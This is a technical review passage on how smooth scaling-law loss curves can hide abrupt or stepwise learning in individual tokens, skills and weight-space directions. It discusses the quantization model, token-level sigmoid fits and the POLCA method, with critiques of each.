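*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same arithmetic in an earlier hypothesis about language models. It suggests that a network learns discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after the network has learned n quanta, the loss it can still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This is a power law, the same smooth form that researchers find when they plot loss against model size, data or training time.

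Small networks trained on 500 subtasks at once showed that a smooth loss curve can contain abrupt changes. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones, and some subtasks appeared much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

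With the frequencies they used (α = 0.4), the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. Going from a guess to a certain, correct answer lowers the loss on an example by 0.69 nats, so learning the first subtask lowers the average loss by 0.24 nats and learning the hundredth lowers it by 0.0004 nats.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result mathematically for two-layer networks. These networks learn each component of their target abruptly, but the many transitions add up to a smooth power law. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) notes that scaling laws measured on a mixture of tasks may hide abrupt transitions in single skills.

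The evidence from language models was less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that the latter rely on several quanta. However, they compared single runs, so some of the sharp drops could be noise, and they acknowledge that the underlying learning may be gradual. Their comparison also shows how loss changes with model size, not over the course of a training run.

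### When a network learns each token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through training. (This is a different team from the one that measured the LLC of single attention heads.) A token here means one word or piece of a word in one particular passage, so the same word elsewhere counts separately. For each token, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to its loss:

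ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here t is the position in training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls by Δ, from about ℓ_end + Δ to about ℓ_end. The learning time τ is the point where half of the fall has happened, and λ sets how sharp the fall is. If Δ is negative, the network gets worse at predicting the token.

The sigmoid's rate of fall is a bell-shaped pulse centred on τ, with area Δ and peak Δλ/4. For example, if a token's loss falls by 0.8 nats and λ is 1 per 1,000 steps, the peak rate is 0.2 nats per 1,000 steps.

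The slope of the aggregate loss is the average of these pulses, so its shape could come from the form of the pulses or from their timing. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues shifted every pulse to the same centre and averaged them into one typical pulse. They then placed a copy of this pulse at every token's learning time and averaged the copies. The result closely matched the measured slope, which suggests that the slope mainly reflects how many tokens the network is learning at each stage.

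Suppose a million tokens each have their loss fall by 0.8 nats over a short period. If 20,000 of them have learning times between steps 10,000 and 11,000, the aggregate loss falls by about 0.016 nats between those steps. If only 5,000 have learning times between steps 40,000 and 41,000, it falls by about 0.004 nats. In the real data, too, many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones, roughly following a power law, so the aggregate curve flattened.

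The experiments cover more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training data, though no single run reached both maximums.

| What the researchers varied | Main runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within a run | 1 | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of training data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

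Only the 1.5-billion-parameter run follows one large network through training. The other two sets compare separately trained networks, so in those sets a token's "learning time" is an amount of data or a model size. These comparisons help explain scaling laws, but they are not evidence about abrupt changes within a run. In a further check on four 19-million-parameter models, the reconstruction matched the slope of the loss with an R² of 0.955 to 0.988 across different training data mixtures and two tokenizers.

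On average, the network learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages earliest, and tokens in reasoning problems and code later. Tokens that require a longer context also came later. Predictions that depend on a hidden state of the world often need a long context, because the clues to that state may be far back in the text. The network may therefore learn many of these predictions late in training, when the aggregate curve is flattest.

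### How abrupt the token-level changes are

The match between the reconstruction and the aggregate loss does not show that individual tokens improve abruptly, partly because a sigmoid has only one transition. Suppose a token's loss falls by one nat at step 20,000 and by another nat at step 40,000 of a 60,000-step run. The best-fitting sigmoid is a single broad fall centred on step 30,000, when the token's loss is flat.

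A sigmoid can also fit a slow change well. The middle 80% of its fall takes 4.4/λ, which is 4,400 steps when λ is 1 per 1,000 steps and 44,000 when λ is 0.1 per 1,000 steps. If λ is very small, the training run covers only the nearly straight middle of the S, so a sigmoid can fit a steady decline almost perfectly. A change is therefore abrupt only if it takes up a small share of the run, regardless of how well the sigmoid fits.

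The shared pulse shape is weaker evidence than it appears. The formula gives every fitted pulse the same bell shape, so pulses can differ only in height and width. The reconstruction also requires only that the average pulse stay the same over training. If the network learned half of its tokens abruptly and half gradually at every stage, the average pulse would stay the same and the reconstruction would succeed, even though no token followed the average.

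Wang and colleagues compared pulses across kinds of text, from web pages to code. The median fall for each kind was within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness was within 16%. This supports using one average pulse, but medians don't measure how much individual tokens vary.

Lining up noisy curves can create a step where none existed. If a token's loss only wanders up and down, the fit will tend to place τ near a large fall, so the average of many such curves, aligned at their fitted centres, will show a fall in the middle. Repeated runs help rule this out. Wang and colleagues show tokens whose losses fell at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, which noise would not produce. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how common such tokens are.

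Their cleanest evidence comes from a synthetic task in which a small transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with answers from 0 to 22. The loss was computed only on the final answer. Most examples started with a loss near 3.14 nats, as expected from guessing among 23 answers. The loss on each example the network learned then fell to almost zero within a limited part of the run. The network learned short expressions before long ones. When all lengths were equally common, the aggregate loss fell in a nearly straight line, with no sign of the separate transitions.

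Real text may be different. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports that token losses in OLMo-2 models are often noisy and have no obvious common shape, though a substantial fraction fit a power law well, falling quickly at first and then more slowly. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that models first learn short word sequences and then gradually refine their predictions of rarer ones.

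In all of these findings, the smooth aggregate curve comes from averaging many different curves, but the findings conflict on whether the individual curves are steps. A sigmoid and a power law can fit a noisy curve about equally well. A fairer test would fit both to the loss curves of the same tokens and compare how well they predict the loss at held-out checkpoints.

Learning times are useful even if the changes are not abrupt. Wang and colleagues took a 290-million-parameter model at step 2,000 and trained it more on samples whose tokens had learning times in the next 1,800 steps. Its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. In the arithmetic task, they shifted 10 percentage points of the training data towards examples that the network was about to learn. The network then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, mainly because learning times moved earlier, while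 the pulses did not get consistently taller. A network that learned each example gradually could benefit in the same way, provided different examples improved at different stages.

### Splitting the loss on a single token

Even the loss on a single token can hide several changes, because predicting that token correctly may require several skills. To get the tens digit of 358 + 267, a network has to add 5 and 6 and also carry a 1 from the ones column. It might learn to add the digits well before it learns to carry.

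Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed projection oriented loss change allocation (POLCA) to separate such changes. It builds on loss change allocation (LCA), an older method that divides a change in loss among the network's individual weights. POLCA instead divides it among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, such as one weight rising by 0.6 for every 0.8 that another falls.

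The method works as follows:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss on a sample of training data curves most sharply, looking only at right angles to the directions already chosen. The chosen directions form the basis.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints comes from the weights' movement in that direction.
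3. Add up these changes over training. The running total is the token's projected loss along that direction.
4. Discard the directions along which the average projected loss rose over the whole run, since these mostly reflect back-and-forth movement.
5. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose projected loss rose, and group the rest by the shape of their curves. The clustering algorithm also sets aside tokens that fit no group.

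The estimate in the second step uses the slope and curvature of the loss. Let m be the distance that the weights move along a direction between two checkpoints. If g is the slope of the token's loss in that direction and c is its curvature, the change in loss is approximately

gm + ½cm²

The first-order term, gm, is the change in loss if the slope stayed constant during the movement. The second-order term, ½cm², corrects for the change in slope. For example, if the slope is −2, the weights move by 0.1 and the curvature is 10, the first term is −0.20 nats and the second is +0.05 nats, so moving in this direction lowers the token's loss by 0.15 nats.

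Kangaslahti and colleagues included the second term because they chose directions with high curvature, where a first-order estimate could be badly wrong. Calculating the curvature separately for every token would take too much compute, so they scale the whole dataset's curvature by how much the token's slope changed relative to the dataset's slope. This assumes that each token's loss is curved in the same directions as the average loss, which they acknowledge is unlikely to be exactly true.

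Hidden breakthroughs are identified with the break-point formula that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average break point of its tokens comes after a chosen step, beyond which the ordinary loss curve is flat.

### Carrying in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that adds three-digit numbers. They trained it for 10,000 steps, and its average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. They knew the position of every output digit in 1,250 sums and whether each digit involved a carry, so they could check whether the clusters matched these two skills.

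Clustering the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not separate the carries. The table gives the highest share of carrying tokens in any one cluster, excluding clusters that mainly reflect the thousands digit, where a carry just means that the digit is 1. "Exact loss" means each token's ordinary loss, before it is divided among directions.

| Method | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
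|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in exact loss between checkpoints | 52.4% | 0% |
| LCA, using 50 individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with directions found from checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |

If the digits in the sums are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so the 51.4% for exact loss is little better than chance. By contrast, the best POLCA cluster consists almost entirely of carries and contains 74% of the carrying tokens that the algorithm assigned to a cluster.

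Part of this advantage comes from POLCA getting more attempts. It clusters the tokens again for every direction, and the table reports the best cluster from up to 50 attempts, whereas exact loss gets only one. Random directions get the same number of attempts and reach 90.2%, so most of the improvement in finding carries does not depend on choosing high-curvature directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the basis and clustering settings that worked best on this arithmetic task, which would tend to raise POLCA's scores.

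The share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs depends much more on the choice of basis than on whether the second-order term is included. Replacing the chosen directions with random ones lowers the share from 35.5% to 3.1% in the same training run.

The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also rather loose. It sets no minimum size, so even a curve with no abrupt change can count. Since 90% of the run comes after step 1,000, dates chosen at random would usually count as hidden. The low share for random directions makes it unlikely that noise alone explains the 35.5%, but requiring a minimum size would make the evidence stronger.

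Averaging the dates causes another problem. If half of a cluster's tokens break at step 400 and half at step 2,000, the average is 1,200, and the whole cluster counts as hidden. The formula also omits the sign change that a falling loss requires. As written, it would count a drop from step 800 to step 1,100 as hidden, although the drop began before the plateau.

A sudden fall in projected loss can also occur without a sudden improvement in prediction. If a token's full loss stays flat while its projected loss falls along one direction, movement in other directions must be raising the loss by about the same amount. POLCA can therefore reveal a change that cancels out within a single token, whereas the token curves of Wang and colleagues reveal changes that disappear only in the average over tokens.

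The carrying result is therefore suggestive evidence about representations. It shows that tokens that need a carry respond similarly to certain changes in the weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not probe the activations for the carry, so the projected curves cannot show when it became decodable. The network could have encoded the carry before its output layer used it, as can happen during a plateau.

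### Grammatical patterns in English

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. Nobody has a complete list of the skills needed to predict English, so they labelled each cluster by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. They counted a label as simple if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of the cluster at a given position.

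They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss rose. Of the 26 that remained, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them formed one cluster, and similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, formed another. At times, the projected loss rose for one of these two clusters while it fell for the other.

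Some clusters showed sudden changes in projected loss while their ordinary loss curves remained smooth. Clustering by ordinary loss revealed abrupt changes only very early in training. These results are evidence that hidden breakthroughs also occur outside arithmetic, but the figure of 22 out of 26 counts directions with simple labels, whether or not they showed breakthroughs. The figure also needs a baseline, because some random groups of tokens would get simple labels too. For instance, nouns are common enough to dominate many groups.

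The filters limit what we can conclude about the whole network from either experiment. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded tokens whose projected losses rose, on average 47% per direction in the arithmetic task and 53% in English, and the clustering algorithm then removed more. Discarding these tokens makes sense for finding skills that a direction helps with, but the resulting clusters describe selected improvements rather than every effect of moving the weights.

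Both models are tiny by current standards. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations, which take a lot of compute in large networks. Random directions would take much less compute and still find carries, but they miss nearly all the late changes. Larger models have more skills to learn, so more changes might overlap and cancel out. It's equally possible that each change becomes more gradual, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

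### How common hidden changes are

After an early period, the aggregate loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly for the rest of training, so most of what the model learns in that time produces no visible drop in the curve. It is much less certain how much of this learning is abrupt. Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to every token's loss, whether it fell suddenly or slowly, so their results don't show what share of the changes were abrupt.

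The closest available figure is the 35.5% of POLCA clusters in the addition network. The same network gives 1.9% with LCA, 3.1% with random directions and 0% with exact loss, so the figure depends on the method at least as much as on the network. It shows that late changes can exist beneath a flat loss curve, but it is not an estimate of how often they occur in other networks.

The share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs can also differ from the share of representations that formed late, because one representation can produce clusters along many directions. Suppose a network learns five skills, four early and one late. If each early skill appears in 5 clusters and the late skill appears in 11, then 11 of the 31 clusters (35.5%) have hidden breakthroughs, even though only one of the five skills formed late. A representation can also produce no clusters if the chosen directions miss it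 or the filters remove its tokens.

Counting tokens distorts the picture differently, because it weights each representation by how often the network uses it. Suppose one representation improves 30% of tokens and 20 others each improve a different 1%. If only the first forms during a visible drop, 95% of the representations are hidden, but they account for only 40% of the improved tokens. Some tokens will also improve because the network has memorised a phrase, without representing any world state.

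To estimate how often world-state representations form without a visible change in the loss curve, researchers would have to list the states in advance and fit probes for each one at every checkpoint. They would then compare the probe scores with the aggregate loss and the loss on tokens that depend on that state. In Othello, these tokens could be moves whose legality depends on a disc that has changed colour. A network that tracks only who placed each disc would predict these moves badly, so the loss on them should fall when the network starts to use information about flips, even if the average over all moves barely changes.
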